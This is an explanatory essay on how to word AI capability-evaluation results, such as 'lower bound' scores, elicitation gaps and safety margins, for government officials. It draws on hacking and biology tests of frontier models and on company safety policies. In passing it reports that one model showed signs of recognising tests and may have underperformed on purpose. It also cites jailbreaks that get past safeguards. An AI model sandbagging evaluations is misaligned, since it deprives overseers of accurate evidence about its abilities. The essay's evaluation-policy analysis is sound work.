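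In an experiment on weather warnings, very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference to people's decisions or to how often they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and that the effect of false alarms was moderate.

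Probabilities also helped in the game described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2016). Participants were more likely to take the action a warning called for when they saw a probability than when they saw only a recommendation. Recommendations alone lost credibility after false alarms. Giving both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation was not an effective substitute for giving the probabilities.

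Studies of drivers have produced less consistent results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for an emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true ones. Two false alarms had no more effect than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable, and cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. False alarms can reduce compliance, but these studies do not show how many warnings an official would tolerate.

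These findings are harder to apply to AI scores than the findings about language. Someone who salts a road finds out by morning whether it was necessary, but an official who reads that a score could be higher may never find out whether that is true, because testers may never try a better method on that model. The statement also doesn't predict an event, so a year without an attack doesn't make it a false alarm, though an official who took it as a forecast of an attack might think it was one.

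*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people become least willing to comply with alerts when they see them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk instead. It also notes that people may judge a missed warning more harshly than an unnecessary one. Later assessments considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, justified although no eruption followed. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism. A few well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that officials may have more to fear from missing a danger than from being too cautious.

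### Whether officials would react differently

Unlike the participants in these experiments, officials can ask the evaluators what a phrase means, and many have staff who check the details. But professional experience alone does not prevent misunderstandings. Teigen describes a health authority that recommended calling any medical risk above 1 percent "high." When researchers asked doctors and students what "high risk" meant to them, both groups put it at around 40 to 50 percent.

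The unstated ceiling is the finding most likely to apply to officials, because it comes from conversational habits they share with everyone else. Officials can also correct for it fairly easily by asking whether the evaluators would have known if the true figure was much higher. The trust results are less certain to apply. Their direction was similar in most of the 12 countries, but participants read about an unfamiliar source once, while an official may have worked with the same testing agency for years.

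Officials may also have strong views about AI regulation. Van der Bles and colleagues studied a similar problem in an experiment on migration figures with about 1,050 people. Participants with negative attitudes toward immigration trusted the figures less overall, but changing how uncertainty was stated affected them much the same as it affected everyone else. However, those participants had no decision to make, whereas an official who wants to approve or restrict a model has a reason to prefer one reading of "at least" over another.

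## Writing the finding for an official

An official can't tell from "at least 38 percent" how hard the evaluators tried, who else could get that score or what to do about it. A briefing can cover all of this in under 120 words if the writer knows beforehand what to include.

In its work on computing budgets, AISI tested one recent model on a set of narrow hacking exercises. At an 80 percent success rate, the model's time horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of 2 hours or more, and a minister must decide whether it applies to this one. Suppose also that the margin of error on the 4-hour figure runs from 2.5 to 6.5 hours. The policy and the margin of error are invented for this example.

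### What the statement should contain

A sound statement has seven parts, and they work best in this order:

1. The result, in terms the reader can picture. "Hacking exercises that take a skilled person 4 hours" is clearer than "a time horizon of 4 hours."
2. The conditions, including the model version, the tools, the budget, any human help and whether safeguards were on. The writer should also name who could reproduce them.
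3. What could make the result too low, such as a small budget or a scaffold that nobody tried.
4. What could make it too high, such as leaked answers or a practice target that nobody was defending.
5. The likely size of each error, or a plain admission that nobody has measured it.
6. The decision that the result bears on.
7. The new evidence that would change the advice.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of how to describe test conditions. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gives the dates when it received access and delivered its final report. It also lists the variants it tested, which shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It reports "mixed changes relative to earlier models" in biological ability, and describes separately how often each variant refused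 dangerous requests. This lets an official distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

The size of the errors is usually the hardest part to write. In the example, the evaluators can get a rough figure for the effect of computing from their two measurements. The budget grew by a factor of 20 and the horizon by a factor of 6. If the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to a power k:

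k = log 6 / log 20 ≈ 0.6

Doubling the budget would then multiply the horizon by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. At 100 million tokens, the model's horizon would be around 6 hours. Two points are too few to tell whether the curve is about to flatten, so this is an educated guess, but it is still more useful to a minister than "could be higher." The evaluators can't make a comparable estimate of what a better scaffold would add, and they should say so.

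If a model scores below the threshold, a better method is the main thing that could change the finding and the advice based on it. If the model scores above the threshold, a better method can't reverse the finding, but proof that the model cheated might.

### Choosing a form

The same result can take several forms:

| Form | The example in that form | In its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
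| Single number with "at least" | At least 4 hours | Short and easy to repeat | Readers tend to assume the true figure is only slightly higher |
| Range | 2.5 to 6.5 hours | Shows how much could be luck, at little cost to trust | The top of the range looks like the model's limit |
| Curve over budget | 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, 4 hours with 50 million | Shows what more money buys | Most officials don't know what a token budget is |
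| Distance from a threshold | Twice the 2-hour threshold | Bears directly on the decision | Only as good as the threshold |
| "Shown" against "not ruled out" | Shown: 4-hour exercises. Not ruled out: exercises that take a full day | Matches what a test can and can't establish | "Not ruled out" could apply to almost anything |

The curve holds the most information. By the same rough calculation, this model would cross the 2-hour threshold at about 16 million tokens, and officials could ask whether the attackers they worry about can pay for that many. But a minister with one page to read needs the distance from the threshold more than the curve, which can go in an annex. The page should still show both budgets if they lead to different decisions, as they do here.

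Reporting how far a score falls below the threshold is risky because the gap can look like a comfortable margin. With the small budget, the model's horizon was only a third of the limit, but with the larger budget it was six times as long, which put it over the limit. A writer who reports such a gap should compare it with the gains that better methods or larger budgets have produced in similar tests.

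A range is a good way to report chance variation in test scores, but not differences in elicitation. In the example, writing "between 40 minutes and 4 hours" would be a mistake because it presents two results from different conditions as one uncertain result. A minister might take the midpoint and conclude that the model is close to the threshold.

### One result written three ways

A bare version reports the small-budget score and nothing else:

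> The model has a cyber time horizon of 40 minutes, which is below the 2-hour threshold.

An alarmist version uses the same two measurements:

> Officials were told this AI could hack for 40 minutes. In fact it can hack for 4 hours, six times longer, and its true power could be far greater. Nobody knows where its limits are, and criminals could already be using it to shut down hospitals and power stations.

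A calibrated version contains all seven parts:

> With about $10 of computing per attempt, this model completes about 80 percent of hacking exercises that take a skilled person 4 hours (margin of error 2.5 to 6.5 hours). That is above your 2-hour threshold. With a twentieth of the computing, it had the same success rate on exercises that take 40 minutes. The model could be more capable than this result shows. Twice the computing might raise the result to about 6 hours, and better software could raise it further, though we cannot say by how much. The result could also overstate the threat, because the exercises have no defenders, and we have not measured how much that matters. We recommend requiring the stronger safeguards. A higher score would not change this advice, but evidence that the model cheated or had seen the exercises before could.

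The bare version is accurate about the small-budget test but would lead the minister to the wrong decision. The calibrated version starts with the larger budget because attackers can afford it. (The $10 is AISI's average for earlier models at that budget.) It also gives the 40-minute figure because the minister may have seen it elsewhere and would otherwise wonder which is right.

The alarmist version treats the horizon as the length of time the model can keep hacking. The calibrated version instead describes the exercises and the success rate, which also removes the jargon. "Six times longer" is correct arithmetic, but it compares two budgets. The alarmist version implies that someone hid the larger figure, and naming the budgets removes that implication.

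The writer can replace "Its true power could be far greater" with an estimate of how much one cause lowers the score and a statement that the other's effect is unknown. That statement has to come right after the estimate, because readers tend to take a number after "could" or "might" as the maximum.

This version leaves out the hospitals and power stations because the exercises didn't test attacks on either. It adds a caveat about defenders, which had no purpose in the alarmist version. The last paragraph gives the minister an action to take and explains why a headline next month about a higher score should not reopen the question.

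The calibrated version recommends the stricter option without using frightening language. AISI similarly writes of its budget findings that "none of this requires dramatic claims about where AI is heading" and that the issue is good measurement.

### How developers and testers word their results

In system cards from 2024 and 2025, the safety reports it publishes with new models, OpenAI described test results as a lower bound because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out abilities that its tests had missed. This is a good list of reasons why a score could be too low, but it includes no reasons why a score could be too high and no estimate of how large any of these effects might be. OpenAI could also attach the same passage to any model without changing it.

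For biological tests, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes and called the result "a conservative upper bound on performance." This is the most the model would have scored in the same setup if it had never refused. Someone might still get a higher score with a better scaffold or fine-tuning, so an official should not treat the figure as a ceiling on the model's ability.

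Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time." Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches it for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. "Cannot rule out" means little by itself, since it is true of any untested model. OpenAI made it informative by adding that the preliminary results were strong and that it had placed earlier models one level lower.

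In November 2026 OpenAI reached the firmer conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, summary quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A positive verdict like this doesn't need the words "lower bound," because a higher score wouldn't change it.

In the same summary, OpenAI states that the smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research. OpenAI words this as flatly as its positive verdicts, so an official who reads only the summary won't learn that inability is harder to prove than ability. The official should ask what methods OpenAI tried before concluding this and how far below the threshold the model was.

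OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz notes that its scores on some biological tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. The scores don't prove this, but a briefing that reported the drop as good news should mention that possibility.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more even-handed. It concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws. It added that the capabilities Irregular had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The word "observed" limits the claim to what Irregular saw, so the claim is compatible with AISI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network. The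 statement "The model cannot attack hardened targets" would not have been compatible with that result.

### Explaining missing tests to governments

A briefing may also have to explain that nobody has built the test an official needs. The AI safety company Apollo Research found the term "evals gap" helpful for this in its discussions with governments, safety institutes and developers. Its paper *The Evals Gap* (2024) defines the gap as the difference between the tests needed to make rigorous safety statements and the tests that exist. This differs from the elicitation gap, which concerns how well a model performs on an existing test. A model could have a small elicitation gap on every available test even if nobody had tested the ability a minister was asking about.

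Apollo Research was concerned that policymakers overestimated how many good tests existed and underestimated how long new ones take to develop. A small research team can spend months developing one high-quality set. The people Apollo spoke to in the field agreed that existing tests could only "spot-check" a type of risk. The term is useful in a briefing because anyone who has dealt with food or tax inspections knows that passing a spot check doesn't clear the whole business.

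Apollo Research also compared capability testing with jailbreaking. Developers try hard to break a model's safeguards before release, yet users have nearly always managed it within hours or days. A few evaluators with limited time face the same problem when they try to predict what everyone else will get a model to do. Apollo Research knew of no principled way to measure "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities through testing.

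The paper's main text includes the familiar warning that absence of evidence for an ability is not strict evidence of its absence, and a footnote adds that it is still some evidence. A briefing should include both points. A thorough search that fails to find an ability should make an official somewhat less worried, and a writer who denies this makes testing sound pointless.

Apollo Research's account is weak evidence that the term works. The company reports its own impression of its conversations, without checking what officials understood afterward. It also builds such tests, and the article calls for more funding for them. Apollo Research admits that it struggled to draw clear conclusions from its own tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, partly because the field lacked well-defined thresholds and partly because it might not have got the model's best performance. Better wording can't supply the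 missing thresholds, so a writer may have to report that a result has no clear bearing on the decision.

### Zero Energy and its coverage

AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, received wide press coverage in December 2026. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has many standard defenses and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 attempts that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

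Even 12 successes in 12 attempts could be partly luck. The lower 95 percent confidence limit on the success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78 percent. It is accurate to write that the model "succeeded in every attempt", but "always succeeds" would overstate the result.

The conditions affect how far the result applies outside the test:

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for ordinary customers, but not for someone who gets around the safeguards |
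| No security team watching | Unknown for a defended network, where the model might be caught |
| Setup error that gave access to internal systems | Too high for an attacker starting from outside |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| No internet access | Probably too low |

The setup error did not give the models any passwords. AISI compared their position to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The next version of the network will test that starting point separately from one outside the network, which should make it possible to measure at least one of these effects. AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more. The floor may be lower for attackers who lack the same access.

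OpenAI reported that in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards would therefore stop most such attempts, but a determined attacker can try many times. The figure doesn't show how many customers could repeat the attack on Zero Energy.

Several headlines used the time of the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes. Examples are Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) and The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), although the second article also gives the median of 15.4 hours and $168. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) put "just over five hours" under the headline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) instead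 led with the number of successes and mentioned the older model's failure directly below, which gives readers a better idea of both reliability and progress.

The most misleading headline came from Poland. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." A reader could easily think that a chatbot had broken into real British systems. The contrast between hours and months is also misleading, as Thesis9 points out about similar coverage, because it compares the time taken to pass the test with the time taken to build it, rather than AI with human attackers.

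The articles gave the caveat about safeguards more prominence than the other caveats. Constantin included it in the summary under the headline and Thesis9 in its first paragraph. Both articles mentioned the setup error in the body, but none of these headlines or the summaries beneath them mentioned it or the missing security team. AISI may have influenced this by what it chose to put first. The introduction to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both state that the safeguards were off, and neither mentions the setup error. However, "safeguards off" is also easier to fit into a headline, and a handful of articles is too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

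An evaluator who wants the test conditions quoted along with the result can put both in one sentence, such as "With its safeguards off and a foothold it should not have had, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours." A journalist quoting that sentence would have to deliberately cut the first half to leave the conditions out.

AISI did something similar in its letter to the British prime minister a few days earlier. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They put "though remain highly uncertain" in the middle of that sentence. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham read out the phrase when he quoted them to a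 parliamentary committee, and added that he did not wish to be alarmist. The phrase gives no probability, so the committee learned that AISI had doubts but not how large they were.

Some advice doesn't depend much on the caveats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). These precautions are sensible even if the test overstated what an outside attacker could do. A decision to restrict a model for ordinary customers would depend much more on how well its safeguards work.

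### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models" and noted that such models were already improving quickly. From that sentence, an official can learn roughly how large the change was and what trend to compare it with.

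Reactions differed widely. Quinn, reporting on AISI's tests, wrote that it was still unclear whether the model posed the threat Anthropic described, because AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped," and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found flaws and what people had contributed. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to a complaint that his explainer had been too alarmist by putting himself at "50/50."

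Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that people had been arguing about different things. Finding a flaw in software is a separate ability from turning a known flaw into a working attack, and there were two versions of the model. Some of the tests that made Mythos look no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used an early version, and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

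Epoch AI built an index from about 15 tests of how well models turn flaws into attacks. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in this skill. Because the interval for Mythos Preview is wide, a briefing that gives the 7-month estimate should also give the interval.

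The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and other AI tools had already searched it, so this result can't settle whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but it is a useful check on the totals.

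A briefing based on this review could read: "The model is about 7 months ahead of trend (3 to 13) at turning known flaws into attacks. We can't tell how much better it is at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose at the same time." An official could use the first sentence to argue for installing security updates faster, and the second to avoid attributing the whole rise in reported flaws to the model. Asking whether the model was "overhyped" would have produced a single answer covering both skills.

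### Faults to look for

An official can often spot a poor statement without knowing anything about the test:

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | The sentence would fit under any other model's score | Name the tool, method or budget that the testers did not try |
| Caveats in one direction only | Every caveat makes the score too low, or every one makes it too high | Ask what someone with the opposite view would object to |
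| Possible ability written as an actual one | "Can break into companies," when the target was a simulation | Put the condition in the same sentence as the result |
| Gap with no size | "Could be much higher" | Give the gain from a similar test, or admit that nobody has measured it |
| Best run written as typical | "In five hours," with no average | Lead with the median and the number of attempts |

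Writers can easily overcorrect for one-sided caveats. Adding one reason for alarm and one for comfort to every result makes the evidence look evenly balanced when it may not be. In the invented briefing, the caveat about defenders affects how dangerous the model would be in a real attack, but it doesn't bring the score back below the policy's 2-hour threshold. The writer should weight each caveat by how much it matters to the decision, and leave out any that couldn't change it.

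## How safety policies and laws treat scores that may be too low

A briefing can warn that a score may be too low and leave the decision to the minister. A policy or law has to settle in advance what happens in that case. Its writers can use four devices:

- A safety margin puts the trigger for stronger safeguards some distance below the capability threshold.
- An elicitation standard tells evaluators how hard to try, usually by naming the attacker whose effort they must match.
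- A retesting rule makes developers test again after a set time or a set gain in computing, since better methods and larger budgets keep appearing.
- A precautionary classification treats a model as over the threshold when the developer can't rule that out.

The devices can partly replace one another. Better elicitation leaves less ability undiscovered, so a developer that tests harder should need a smaller margin.

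### A margin in numbers

Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that could solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks in a criminal group's hands. A developer's test gives 38 percent, which looks comfortably low. The regulator subtracts an allowance for each thing that could have kept the score down:

trigger = threshold − (luck + better method + larger budget + gains before the next test)

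With invented but plausible allowances of 6, 10, 10 and 4 points, the margin is 30 points and the trigger is 30 percent, which the model's score exceeds. The budget allowance assumes that the group could buy four times as many tokens and that each doubling adds about 5 points, as AISI found for hacking.

The developer can accept the safeguards or replace one of the assumptions with a measurement. If it repeats the test with four times the budget, it no longer needs the allowance for a larger budget, and the margin shrinks to 20 points. The table shows two possible results.

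| Test | Score | Margin | Trigger | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 38% | 30 points | 30% | Yes |
| Four times the budget, little gain | 39% | 20 points | 40% | No |
| Four times the budget, large gain | 48% | 20 points | 40% | Yes |

This kind of margin encourages careful testing, because a developer that tests carelessly has to accept a lower trigger. The allowance for a better method is its weak point, because it has to be based on experience with other tests. A ten-point allowance would cover the gain from moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code, but not the 29 points that better elicitation added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software test.

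Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set its margin in "effective compute," which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw training compute. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, so one good new technique could use up the remaining margin. The policy also called for retesting every three months to catch such techniques, but one that appeared just after a test could go unnoticed until the next.

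### The European Union's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines a margin, an elicitation standard and retesting. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the attackers in each risk scenario could realistically do. Matching the attackers is the same idea as defining capability for a particular actor.

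Developers also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, the margin has to account for gaps and limitations in the model evaluations and for the risk that safeguards will fail. The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin, so an official who receives a developer's assessment should ask how the developer chose it. Gilbert + Tobin also describes lighter tests throughout a model's life, in addition to the full assessment before release.

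The code is voluntary. A developer can instead show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, has a detailed elicitation standard. Tests should "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract." Evaluators should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it, evaluators should also try fine-tuning.

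OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling," and promises to reassess its tests as techniques change. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting them fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment.

OpenAI's framework is weakest at the point where the company decides what to do about the scores. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. If a model scores below these thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. The framework doesn't require a margin at this step, so any allowance for ability that the tests missed has to be built into the thresholds. An outsider can't easily tell whether it is.

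OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It adds "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached."

According to the same OpenAI document, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. This seems to contradict the usual asymmetry between success and failure, but it makes sense for tests of a single necessary skill. A model that can't correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure probably can't guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, while a model that can correct them may still lack other necessary skills. However, failure is informative only if the evaluators elicited the tested skill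 well.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

Anthropic's first policy required it to spend 1 percent of compute on elicitation and to keep the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these fixed numbers with more general requirements, such as matching the effort expected of potential attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the size of the buffer. After the October 2024 change, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold.

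Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, has no numerical margin or specific standard for elicitation. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence on what its models can do, the safeguards in place and its reasons for continuing. It also has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

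For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation to the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it regardless of what competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. An argument can take account of evidence that a fixed buffer would ignore, but it gives an outside reader less to check.

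Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) creates something like a margin by adding an earlier threshold. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", which the company introduced in April 2026. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind assesses the risk and adds proportionate safeguards, before the model reaches the "critical capability level" that calls for the strictest measures. A model whose abilities are underestimated may therefore already have some safeguards when it reaches the critical level. But if the tests miss enough of its ability, it could pass both levels unnoticed.

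### Rules in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the elicitation standard and the safety margin. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply, including its commitment to "appropriate safety margins", which it doesn't specify. GovAI notes that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act. State law has made some voluntary practices compulsory without making them more precise. An auditor could check whether a company tested a model as thoroughly as it promised, but would have little to check if the company promised only to use appropriate methods.

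The White House's framework for testing advanced models is voluntary. The White House had not released the text by September 2026, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not check whether it sets an elicitation standard or a margin.

### Decisions made as a precaution

Developers have already acted on the possibility that their tests missed something. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft and which no earlier model had needed. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, although it had not established that the model could do so.

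OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, which means able to meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could do so. In February 2026 the company released the first model that it treated as High in hacking.

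Anthropic took a middle course that same month. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, although its policy required a similar analysis only for models over the threshold (Anthropic, 2026).

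OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing costs of the activity it covered. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development of a model that reaches Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. While it was unclear whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI continued some training and testing under the new controls.

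Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra also did much better than its predecessor on that test. In other assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The precaution had protected the model while the evidence was incomplete.

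In biology, the evidence on the same model was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High level, with indicative thresholds based on how well human experts did:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
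| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the threshold on two tests, and on three once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The adjustment works like a margin that varies by test. It was 4 points for published procedures and almost 27 for practical knowledge.

OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High." It added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change this conclusion, and that the last two tests in the table may have become too easy to be useful. Without those two tests, one would remain above the threshold and one below.

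OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the provisional thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. It came closest on a test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical. The card gives no estimate of how much a better method might have raised the 0.528 score.

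These cases are too few to show how often such precautions turn out to be necessary. The Astra decision on hacking proved necessary within a month. The biological classifications are harder to check, because a company can't safely test whether a beginner could build a weapon with its model.

### The charge that weak tests supported safety claims

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not justified their claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. The companies rarely explained how their results supported those claims or what score would have worried them. In some tests they withheld useful tools from the model or allowed it only one attempt. Other evaluators had got better results. He also objected that nobody held the companies to their methods, and that they sometimes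 abandoned a standard without explanation.

Earlier evidence supports part of this. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated a model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that many of the scores OpenAI reported for its o1 model were so unreasonably low that they should not be taken seriously as assessments.

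A weak test can still support a safety claim if the model scores far enough below the threshold. If a model scores 5 percent and the threshold is 60 percent, adding the missing techniques is unlikely to close the gap. This argument only works if the company states the threshold and gives some idea of how much the techniques might add. Stein-Perlman found this information missing.

Some later reports are better in this respect. The Astra card gives thresholds, results for human experts and scores adjusted for refusals, so a reader can see why OpenAI reached its verdict. It describes the elicitation effort only in general terms, saying that OpenAI tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant." Anthropic now has a procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports, including the quality of their reasoning. The review is compulsory only if the trust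 that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. None of this shows that the companies were responding to Stein-Perlman in particular.

### Testing that lags behind the models

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled mathematically what happens when regulators rely on lower bounds while AI keeps improving. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5. An AI's true level is y. Evaluators run tests at many levels, and their estimate ŷ is the highest level at which a test detects the ability. Tests above the true level never detect the ability, so ŷ can't exceed y.

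The quality of the tests is a detection rate, k. If it is the same at every level, the chance that the estimate is still below some level x is:

P(ŷ < x) = e^(−k(y − x))

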